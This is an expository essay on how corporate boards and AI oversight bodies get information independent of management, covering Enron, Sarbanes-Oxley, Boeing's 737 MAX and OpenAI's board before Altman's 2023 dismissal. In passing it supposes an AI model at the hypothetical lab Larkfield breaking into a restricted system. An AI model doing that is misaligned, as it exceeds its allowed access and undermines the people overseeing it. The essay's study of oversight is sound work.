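The difficulty of getting information about a company can change, because directors can demand better information and executives may supply it to attract good directors. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) tested whether companies became more transparent when stock exchanges made them appoint a majority of independent directors. The figures here come from a 2013 draft of the paper. Between 2000 and 2004, the share of independent directors rose from 40% to 58% at companies that had to change, and from 72% to 74% at companies that already complied.

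Armstrong and colleagues mainly used share trading to measure information asymmetry among investors. Dealers sell a share for slightly more than they pay for it, partly to protect themselves against traders who know more than they do. The researchers estimated how much of the price gap came from this protection. An 18-percentage-point rise in the proportion of independent directors lowered that amount by about 6%. Management also published more earnings forecasts, and more analysts followed the company. In the draft, they found no significant change in the quality of the accounts.

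A further test compared 328 companies that were exempt from the exchange rule, because they had a controlling owner, with 328 similar companies that were not. The exempt companies still had to obey the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so a general improvement in disclosure should have appeared in both groups. Information asymmetry fell more in the companies that had to change their boards, which makes it more likely that the board changes caused the drop.

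Some of the improvement came before the new directors joined. Among companies that complied late, analyst coverage rose mostly in the first half of the period. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that these companies may have had trouble attracting directors without first becoming more transparent. A prospective member of a consent body may have similar bargaining power and could ask for access to records as a condition of joining.

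The results were less encouraging at companies with well-entrenched management, which Armstrong and colleagues identified by how many shares insiders owned and how many independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. At these companies, management's forecasts became less precise after the board changed, and to some extent less frequent, but the other measures of transparency showed no clear difference. So the evidence that executives respond to a tougher board by disclosing less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts, is limited to forecasts, the kind of disclosure that management controls most easily.

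*The Effect of Board Independence on Information Asymmetry* (Goh, Lee and colleagues, 2016) also found, by a different method, that companies with more independent boards had less information asymmetry among investors. The study used directors' connections to other boards and the local supply of outside directors to separate the effect of independence from its causes. Part of the effect came through management's forecasts and analysts' coverage, and analysts' coverage accounted for between 55.5% and 96.9% of that part. Independent boards thus seem to have reduced information asymmetry largely by attracting outside analysts who examined the company for themselves.

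These findings concern information that investors can see. Armstrong and colleagues argue that public disclosure also helps directors, because executives take a legal risk if they publish something false and because analysts and auditors check what they publish. But a company could publish better forecasts while telling its board nothing new about a dangerous product.

Guay told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that independent directors typically spend four to six days a year on a company. He thought management was a perfectly reasonable source of information most of the time, but that when executives were doing something they shouldn't, "managers are not going to give you that information." He recommended relying on many other people who examine the company, including auditors, regulators, creditors and employees. A committee judging internal deployment, like Larkfield's,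 has few such people to draw on.

### Whether a gap in information is useful

Some researchers do not think outside directors should try to close the information gap with management. Brennan, Kirwan and Redmond (2016), in *Accountability processes in boardrooms*, argue that a board cannot be effective without information asymmetry. They reason that directors who knew everything management knew would have no important questions to ask, because they could answer them themselves. Outsiders are useful, in their view, because managers have to explain what the outsiders do not know. They repeated this argument in Board Agenda.

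The argument also rests on managers and directors having different kinds of knowledge. Managers learn from direct experience, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning they have never put it into words and might find it hard to. Directors work with papers, reports and presentations. By questioning managers, directors force them to state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. Brennan and colleagues think that equal knowledge is an unrealistic goal and that directors are better off accepting the difference and using it.

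This argument is conceptual, and Brennan and colleagues did not test it against company results. It fits some of what happens in meetings, where an ignorant question can expose a weak assumption. It also shows why a consent body should not try to become a second management team, since members who worked in the laboratory every day might come to share the views of the people they were meant to judge.

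But the argument does not show that management should be the only source of answers. Brennan and colleagues accept that some governance failures happen because someone deliberately withholds information from the board. At Larkfield, a committee member could ask a good naive question about why outside testing takes three weeks, but the chief executive's reply would be hard to judge without the testers' records. An adviser who had read those records could help the members judge it without turning them into insiders. Members benefit from having different habits and perspectives from management, but they gain no similar benefit from not knowing that a model broke into a restricted system last month.

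### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Most of these studies measure profit, share value or transparency, which are poor substitutes for safety. Profit reflects a product's harm only if the company ends up paying for it. A board that blocked a profitable model because it would have endangered the public would look like a failure by Duchin and colleagues' measures, while a board that approved the same model could look excellent for years.

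Rare disasters are also almost impossible to study in this way. Suppose that better-informed directors halved the yearly risk of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over four years, the 543 companies in the study by Armstrong and colleagues that had to change their boards would have had about one disaster on average instead of two, a difference nobody could distinguish from luck. The dozen or so AI companies with safety frameworks would take about 180 years to produce the same amount of data.

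Unlike many consent bodies, outside directors can usually dismiss the chief executive, a stronger threat than refusing one proposal. Their motives also differ, since most have a duty to shareholders and many own shares. The median holding among independent directors in Ravina and Sapienza's data was worth about $284,000. A trustee without shares has less reason to favour profit over safety, but also less money at stake if the work goes badly. None of the studies isolates the effect of giving directors their own staff or a protected way to communicate with employees.

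The findings on fraud and restatements are the most relevant to hidden safety failures, because they concern bad news that someone inside the company may want to conceal. But accountants can check a company's books against an established standard and outside evidence such as bank records. Safety researchers may disagree about whether a test result is alarming at all, and even an honest executive can present one side of that disagreement to the board as settled.

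## Audit committees and Boeing's board

American law has done more to inform directors about company accounts than about almost anything else. After the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, Congress strengthened audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's accounts and its auditors. Boeing's board had an audit committee, but according to a lawsuit by Boeing's stockholders, the directors had no regular source of information on whether the company's aircraft were safe.

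### What Enron's directors knew

Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, also ran two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. The board allowed this in 1999, knowing that he would have an interest on both sides of the deals. Some of the deals set up vehicles called Raptors, which were supposed to cover Enron's losses if its investments fell in value. But the Raptors' money came mainly from Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, found that deals of this kind inflated reported earnings by almost $1 billion in five quarters.

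All three investigators were Enron directors. Winokur had been on the board when it approved the deals, and only Powers and Troubh wrote the part that judges the board's conduct.

The directors had tried to control the conflict of interest. They required the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, to review every deal with the partnerships, and the audit committee was to review the deals once a year. By February 2001 the directors had adopted or heard about many more controls, including approval forms, a checklist and a review of Fastow's earnings from the partnerships, but management operated nearly all of them.

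Powers and colleagues found at least five respects in which the directors' committees did not get important information.

| Subject | What directors heard | What they did not hear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals with the partnerships in 1999 | A list of eight | There were ten |
| LJM2's expected yearly return | 17.95%, in May 2000 | Fastow gave LJM2's investors a figure of 51% that October |
| The Raptors in February 2001 | A general discussion | Two of them owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay |
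| The Raptors in March 2001 | Apparently nothing | The gap had reached about $500 million, and management moved contracts for some $800 million of Enron shares to avoid reporting a loss |
| The auditor's opinion in February 2001 | No material weaknesses | Partners at the audit firm had met a week earlier to discuss serious concerns |

Causey said he did not know his list was incomplete. That is plausible, because he had no procedure for identifying every deal. Larkfield's committee could have the same problem with a register of incidents, and would need someone outside management to look for missing entries.

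According to the inquiry, Enron's audit committee met partners from the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, in February 2001 without management in the room, to ask whether they had any concerns. There is no evidence that the partners raised any about LJM, although Andersen knew about the problem. Enron had paid Andersen $5.7 million for advice on LJM and a related partnership, on top of its normal audit fees, so the firm perhaps had more to lose by speaking than by keeping quiet.

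Enron's staff also knew that something was wrong. In March 2000 the treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, who reported to Fastow, complained to Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling. McMahon's notes for the meeting describe pressure to agree to a deal that he thought was bad for Enron. Skilling remembered only a conversation about McMahon's pay. Neither of them told the board, and McMahon soon moved to another job in the company.

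Powers and Troubh blamed the directors for not asking for more information and for not understanding what they had, but not for failing to act on what others had hidden from them. Handwritten notes suggest that when the finance committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000, its members heard that it would not transfer economic risk, which a hedge must do. The committee approved the deal after a presentation that also listed "accounting scrutiny" first among the risks and offered the reassurance that Causey and Andersen had reviewed it.

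Enron's audit and finance committees also had little time. They usually met for one or two hours on the afternoon before a board meeting, and the board held five regular meetings a year. Their annual reviews of the LJM deals reportedly took ten to fifteen minutes. In October 2000 the finance committee agreed that another committee should check what Fastow earned from the partnerships, but nobody checked for a year. He had made at least $30 million. Some witnesses told the inquiry that asking him directly would have been intrusive, but Powers and Troubh thought the board could simply have asked for his tax return.

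The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was harsher, concluding in July 2002 that Enron's directors had known of many questionable practices and let them continue. In February 1999, for example, Andersen had told the audit committee that some of the company's accounting was high-risk, and no director had asked for a second opinion. The directors replied that management and Andersen had misled them. Both accounts could be partly true. Better information would probably have exposed the shortfall in the Raptors, but the directors also did not act on warnings they did receive.

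### The powers in section 301

Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Under section 301, the audit committee of a listed company hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. The auditor must report directly to the committee, according to FindLaw's summary of the SEC's rules, *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. The committee must also set up a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential, anonymous route for employees.

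The committee may hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The law, reproduced in Fulcrum's *Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley*, requires the company to pay for them and for the auditor, and lets the committee decide how much funding is appropriate. Executives therefore cannot block an awkward inquiry by refusing to pay for it.

At Enron, these powers would have given Andersen a reason to please the audit committee rather than Fastow, and given McMahon somewhere to take his complaint. The right to hire advisers might have made less difference, because the directors had not sought outside advice on the partnerships even though Powers and Troubh thought they could have.

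Section 301's complaint procedure covers accounting, so a company can comply and still give an engineer no way to tell directors about a dangerous product. (California has since required large AI developers to set up an anonymous channel for safety concerns.) The section also guarantees funding for auditors and advisers, but not for permanent staff to follow the company between meetings.

The New York Stock Exchange went further and required every company it lists to have an internal audit function, which checks the company's controls. A company may hire an outside firm to do this work, but not the firm that audits its accounts. The audit committee must meet the internal auditors separately from management. Nasdaq, the other main American exchange, proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it after companies objected.

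### Whether the powers helped

The effect of section 301 is hard to measure. Almost all listed companies came under it at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group of exempt companies for comparison. The same Act also created a new regulator for auditors and made executives certify the accounts, and the effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of section 301. The studies of board independence rules did have a comparison group, but they tested who sat on a board rather than what its committees could do.

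The evidence is probably best for complaint procedures. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports that employees of American listed companies had made through one provider's systems. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's use of its system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the following three years and 20.4% less money paid in settlements. Well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits, so the complaints may not be the cause. But the result is a good reason for a board not to treat few complaints as a sign that all is well.

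A 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, is consistent with this. It covered 1,921 cases of fraud by people inside organisations. Tips led to the detection of 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors detected 14% and outside auditors 3%. Fraud examiners supplied the cases, many of which were ordinary theft, and the survey does not include undetected fraud.

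In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2015) combined survey data on internal audit teams with records of misconduct by managers. Misconduct was less likely at companies with better teams, even after Ege allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor. It was similarly less likely where the internal auditors were more competent. These are again correlations, and managers who plan to cheat have a reason to keep the audit team weak.

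The evidence on control over the outside auditor is less encouraging. For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors, who thought that audit committees had become much more active and better informed since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But many said that management was still the driving force when a company appointed or dismissed its auditor. The committee had gained formal authority over the auditor, but executives worked with the auditor every day and kept much of the real authority.

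When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, who had no earlier opinions of their own to defend and good reason to look hard. This gave researchers an unusual chance to test how much auditors miss. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared these companies with others and estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. The frauds they studied mostly began before the reforms could have had much effect, so the estimate doesn't show how well section 301 works. It does suggest that an auditor can examine a company's books every year and still miss a great deal.

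### What reached Boeing's board

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

Boeing's stockholders sued its directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery under the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case in the same court. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to the board, and must not knowingly ignore those reports. Stockholders seldom win such cases, because they have to show that directors acted in bad faith, not just that the reporting system worked badly.

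*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) had recently made these claims somewhat easier to bring. The case concerned a listeria outbreak that killed three people who had eaten products made by Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream company. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board allegedly had no food-safety committee and no rule requiring managers to tell directors about contamination. The company argued that it was subject to food-safety regulation and that managers reported to the board on operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the directors themselves had to try to monitor a risk so central to the business.

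The Court of Chancery ruled on the Boeing claim in September 2021, before any trial. At that stage it had to accept the stockholders' factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favour, so its description of the board is not a finding of fact. The stockholders did have internal documents, including board minutes, to support their claims.

On this account, none of the board's committees was specifically responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. The risks the audit committee dealt with were mainly financial. The board did not regularly discuss safety at its meetings, and employees had no channel for taking safety complaints to directors. Management told the board about safety when it chose to, and passed on mostly favourable or strategic information.

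People lower in the company had some worrying information. A congressional inquiry later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and had considered the result catastrophic. A director who had read every paper sent to the board might never have learned of the test, or even that MCAS existed.

After the first crash, the directors still depended on the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who assured them that the aircraft was safe. They held their first call about the crash almost four weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the board considered an internal investigation but postponed it at least until regulators had finished theirs. By the time of the second crash the next month, the board had read press reports that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from pilots,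 but had allegedly accepted management's response.

The court let the claim against the directors proceed on both parts of the Caremark duty. It could reasonably infer that the board had made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for safety, and that it had then ignored the warning from the first crash. Occasional reports at management's discretion did not count as a reporting system. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. In a law firm commentary titled *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) placed the ruling in a series of recent cases in which Delaware judges had found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster.

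The directors settled for $237.5 million, so no trial tested the stockholders' allegations. JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes, called the sum staggering and repeated the stockholders' allegation that the board had focused on rapid production.

The ruling sets a low standard for the information a board must have. A board that put safety on every agenda and listened to management's briefings would probably satisfy the Caremark duty, even if the briefings left out the most important facts. Directors have to try to inform themselves, but the law does not require them to have a source outside management's control.

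### Boeing's new committee and the door plug

Boeing's board did more than this minimum. In 2019 it set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and the company created a central safety organisation. Boeing also gave employees a system called Speak Up for reporting concerns anonymously. In the settlement, it agreed to add a director with relevant safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsperson for staff.

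On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737 MAX shortly after the plane left Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair some rivets and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but nobody had made one, so no inspector checked the work. In June 2025 the investigators concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

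Even a safety committee with full audit access could not have read the missing record. But an auditor might have found the weakness by comparing the work done on a sample of aircraft with the paperwork for it, since the investigators found that workers had been failing to follow the parts-removal procedure for years. It is less clear whether the committee ever heard of these failures.

In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration reported on Boeing's safety culture. The panel, which had begun work before the door-plug accident, reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents and interviewed over 250 people. It found that senior management and other employees viewed the safety culture differently. Employees also had doubts about whether Speak Up, the company's reporting channel, was anonymous and whether they would be safe from retaliation. These doubts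 might make many of the people who knew most hesitate to use it.

The reforms put safety on the board's agenda more quickly than they gave the board reliable knowledge of what happened on the factory floor. One accident does not prove that the new committee was useless, since it may have caught other problems that outsiders would be unlikely to hear about.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett's proposal would bring the New York Stock Exchange's arrangement to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. It draws on a framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main body, that divides risk management among three groups. Research and product teams handle the risks of what they build, and risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both and tell the board whether the whole system works.

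Schuett argues that AI developers need internal auditors because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and because the companies do not seem to follow good practice in managing risk. The auditors would look for practices that do not work. At Larkfield, they could check whether the security team logged every near-miss. They would be less help in deciding how much risk is acceptable once the facts are clear.

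Besides capture by senior management, Schuett names two limits of internal audit. It adds friction, since researchers must spend time answering questions and producing records. It also depends on individual auditors' ability to recognise practices that do not work. Financial auditors come from a large trained profession, but the people best able to judge whether a test would catch a dangerous ability in an AI model are often those who design such tests. Many of them already work for the teams that the auditors would have to examine.

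## OpenAI's board before November 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but got most of its information from him. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman because the directors no longer trusted what he told them. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

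### The board's powers and sources

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit company, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The board could dismiss the chief executive and choose its own members. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, testified that she had hoped this structure would resist pressure from investors. But the board evidently did not have to approve each release, since directors learned of ChatGPT only after its launch.

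By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company. The outside directors were McCauley, Helen Toner (an AI policy expert from Georgetown University) and Adam D'Angelo (the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora). The outside directors needed the vote of at least one insider to remove Altman.

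The board does not seem to have had its own staff. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. OpenAI did not create an anonymous hotline for employees until March 2024. Before then, the directors mostly learned what Altman told them, what other insiders chose to mention and what they happened to hear elsewhere.

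The directors had some trouble adding an expert in AI safety to the board. They considered four researchers, but Toner said in a deposition that Altman stalled, mostly proposed people from commercial start-ups, and contributed significantly to a deadlock (quoted in Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*).

Toner also described an attempt to remove D'Angelo in April 2023, after he became more active in governance. Altman told the board that D'Angelo had too large a conflict of interest because a Quora product used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own advanced models would disqualify a member. Brockman then gave a different reason, and Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse. Their concern about D'Angelo may have been genuine, but a board without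 staff depends heavily on its most inquisitive members, so it loses a good deal if management can push one out.

### What Altman allegedly withheld or misstated

When the board dismissed Altman, it said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Toner gave several in a May 2024 podcast interview, described in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its launch or disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. She also said that he had given inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's few formal safety processes and lied to other directors to get her off the board.

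Much of the sworn evidence on these points comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued in 2024 and accused its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Lawyers took depositions in 2025, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyers used the former directors' complaints to attack Altman's credibility, though his honesty was not the legal question, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

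On 18 May, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, the radio station WMOT (2026) reported. The jury did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes what the directors said about Altman.

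The witnesses testified under oath, but several had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to them losing their board seats. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, had since founded rival companies, although Sutskever also had a reason not to damage OpenAI because he still held a financial interest in it.

In her deposition, McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to Altman's dismissal. One was the failure to appoint a safety expert to the board. The table lists the other five, with the Startup Fund from Toner's account. OpenAI ran the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with Microsoft to review models before release. The last column is a judgement about what could have revealed the truth without Altman's help.

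| Subject | What the directors alleged about Altman | Withheld or misstated | What could have revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | He did not tell the board before the launch | Withheld | A list of planned releases |
| OpenAI Startup Fund | He did not disclose that he owned it | Withheld | The fund's ownership papers |
| Test of GPT-4 in India | He did not disclose that it had started without DSB review | Withheld | The DSB's files |
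| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | He said the DSB had approved them all | Misstated | The DSB's files |
| GPT-4 Turbo | He said the legal department thought it needed no DSB review | Misstated, to Murati | A question to the head of the legal department |
| Toner's seat | He said McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave | Misstated | A conversation between directors |

The directors learned some of the withheld facts by luck. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she discovered ChatGPT through screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about it. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

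OpenAI's management may not have meant to hide ChatGPT from the board. The company reportedly planned it as a low-key research preview, and a similar model had been available to developers since March 2022, so an executive who expected little from the launch might have failed to mention it. In that case, management still badly misjudged what the board needed to hear.

According to Toner's deposition, the board learned who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund after guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it was fair to OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board and some executives, and the replies revealed that Altman owned the fund. This mattered to Toner because Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. On her account, he had therefore withheld his ownership of the fund from the directors and given them a misleading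 impression of his independence.

The dispute over Toner's seat began in October 2023, when she published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman objected, and so did Sutskever, who testified that he had thought the paper close to obviously inappropriate for a director and that he had at one point supported removing her. The directors' complaint was that Altman had misrepresented McCauley's opinion to another board member. McCauley could judge this without documents because she knew what she had said.

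Altman has said little in public about why the directors lost trust in him. When The Verge asked, he said it was a better question for them. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reports that in March 2024 he apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". Toner acknowledged in her interview that he could give a harmless explanation for any single incident. She and her colleagues relied on the pattern across incidents, which is harder for an outsider to check.

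### The Deployment Safety Board

The DSB was separate from the nonprofit's board. Microsoft (2023) described its process in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or deployment in further products. Staff prepared a detailed file on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, with adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. The DSB had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

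The directors could have used these files to check what Altman told them. A director with audit access could have asked for the file on each release and noticed if one was missing. Judging whether a review was any good would have been harder. Toner testified that building AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, which made safety hard to test, and that the DSB's methods had only gradually become "somewhat less slapdash".

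The test in India is the clearest case of a release without review. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because she thought OpenAI needed reliable habits before its models became more powerful.

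Warren and Trahan wrote in *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* that Microsoft first denied the test and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle and the press asked questions. Microsoft ran the test, so the directors could fairly blame Altman for not telling them only if he had known about it in time. A direct channel to employees might have served the directors better than honest briefings from management, because employees knew about the test.

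*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's sworn account of the dispute about GPT-4 Turbo. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure that the DSB reviewed the model. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

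On this account, Altman made a false statement about safety, but it did not lead to an unreviewed release. Musk's lawyer, however, asked David Schizer, a former law school dean and paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The question was hypothetical, and Murati's testimony suggests that the release did not happen that way. Even so, the board could reasonably have worried that the safeguard had depended on one executive's decision to check.

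### Documents from two executives

In the autumn of 2023, two executives began telling the directors what they knew. Toner testified that this started when Sutskever asked to talk and expressed serious concerns about Altman's honesty. After several conversations, the outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against each other. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots. Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

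Sutskever sent the memo about Altman to the three outside directors by disappearing email. He testified that he had not sent it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions with the directors. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns materially advanced the board's own.

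For at least a year, Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal. He testified that he waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive may tell a friendly board more. But a board that seems close to the chief executive may hear less from everyone else. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board throughout that year, so even an insider with a vote may keep quiet until he thinks the other directors will listen.

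The memo gave the directors evidence that had not come from Altman, but nobody had checked it properly. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer without asking Brockman. He did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and in 2025 he still did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB.

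When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said that it had not occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati. By 2025 he thought that second-hand knowledge was useful but needed further investigation. The memo had suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but he could not recall discussing such interviews with the directors.

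The directors had an understandable reason to be careful about asking, since Altman would probably have heard about it if they had interviewed half a dozen managers. This would have been less of a problem for a board with its own staff or a regular right to inspect records. Someone could have read the DSB's files and spoken to Kwon as part of routine work, without revealing that the directors were thinking of dismissing the chief executive.

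### From the dismissal to Altman's return

On 16 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI announced the decision the next day. According to Fortune (2023), the company told employees over the weekend that a "breakdown in communications" had led to the dismissal, which had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. Employees who had learned to trust Altman therefore had little reason to think that the board was protecting the public.

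Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire OpenAI's staff. Within days, more than 750 of them had signed a letter in which they threatened to leave unless the directors reversed their decision. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal came during a tender offer that would let them sell some of their shares. McCauley testified that the board gave way after staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore him.

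Murati's was the first signature on the letter. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but Toner testified that she did not seem interested in telling her team that she had. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". Murati, however, testified that she wanted Altman back because OpenAI was at risk of falling apart and the board had not followed a transparent process that people could trust. She could consistently have believed both that Altman had misled her and that his sudden removal would do more harm than good.

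Sutskever signed the letter too. He withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Text messages from the time suggest he held about $4 billion in vested shares, though he testified that he was not worried about losing them. He had expected employees not to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

The directors also seem to have had no workable plan for what to do after removing Altman. Within days, they replaced Murati, the interim chief executive, with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Sutskever testified that the board discussed a merger that weekend that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Executives argued in a meeting with the directors that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent, which was a defensible reading of a charity's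 duties but unlikely to persuade employees who would lose their jobs.

On 21 November the board decided to bring Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board, with Taylor as chair.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the dismissal. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of witnesses, including members of the old board, and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. It did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024).

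According to OpenAI's summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The summary said that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had moved quickly, without making a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor stressed that they had acted in good faith, and said that he and his colleagues unanimously considered Altman and Brockman the right leaders for OpenAI.

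WilmerHale also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. This can be consistent with McCauley's list, half of which concerns the DSB. The directors could have thought that none of OpenAI's current products was dangerous and still have objected to false or missing information about how the company reviewed them. McCauley testified that the board doubted whether it could trust the information it needed to make decisions. The finding therefore doesn't show that the directors had been well informed about safety.

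WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. That supports the view that the directors acted because they thought Altman had not been candid, but OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether he misled them about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or the DSB. The full report might settle some of this. Zilis testified that the public had not learned what really happened.

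The committee that hired WilmerHale also had to decide whether to keep Altman. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and Taylor had apparently said he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers. A review by a body without a stake in Altman's return would have been more convincing, but that body would have needed the same access to documents and witnesses.

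### Missing information and missing support

Poor information explains much of the board's behaviour before November 2023. The directors said they often learned of problems late and could not tell how well the DSB was working. With access to the DSB's files and a list of planned releases, they would probably have found three of the six failures in the table, and a direct channel might have alerted them to the India test sooner.

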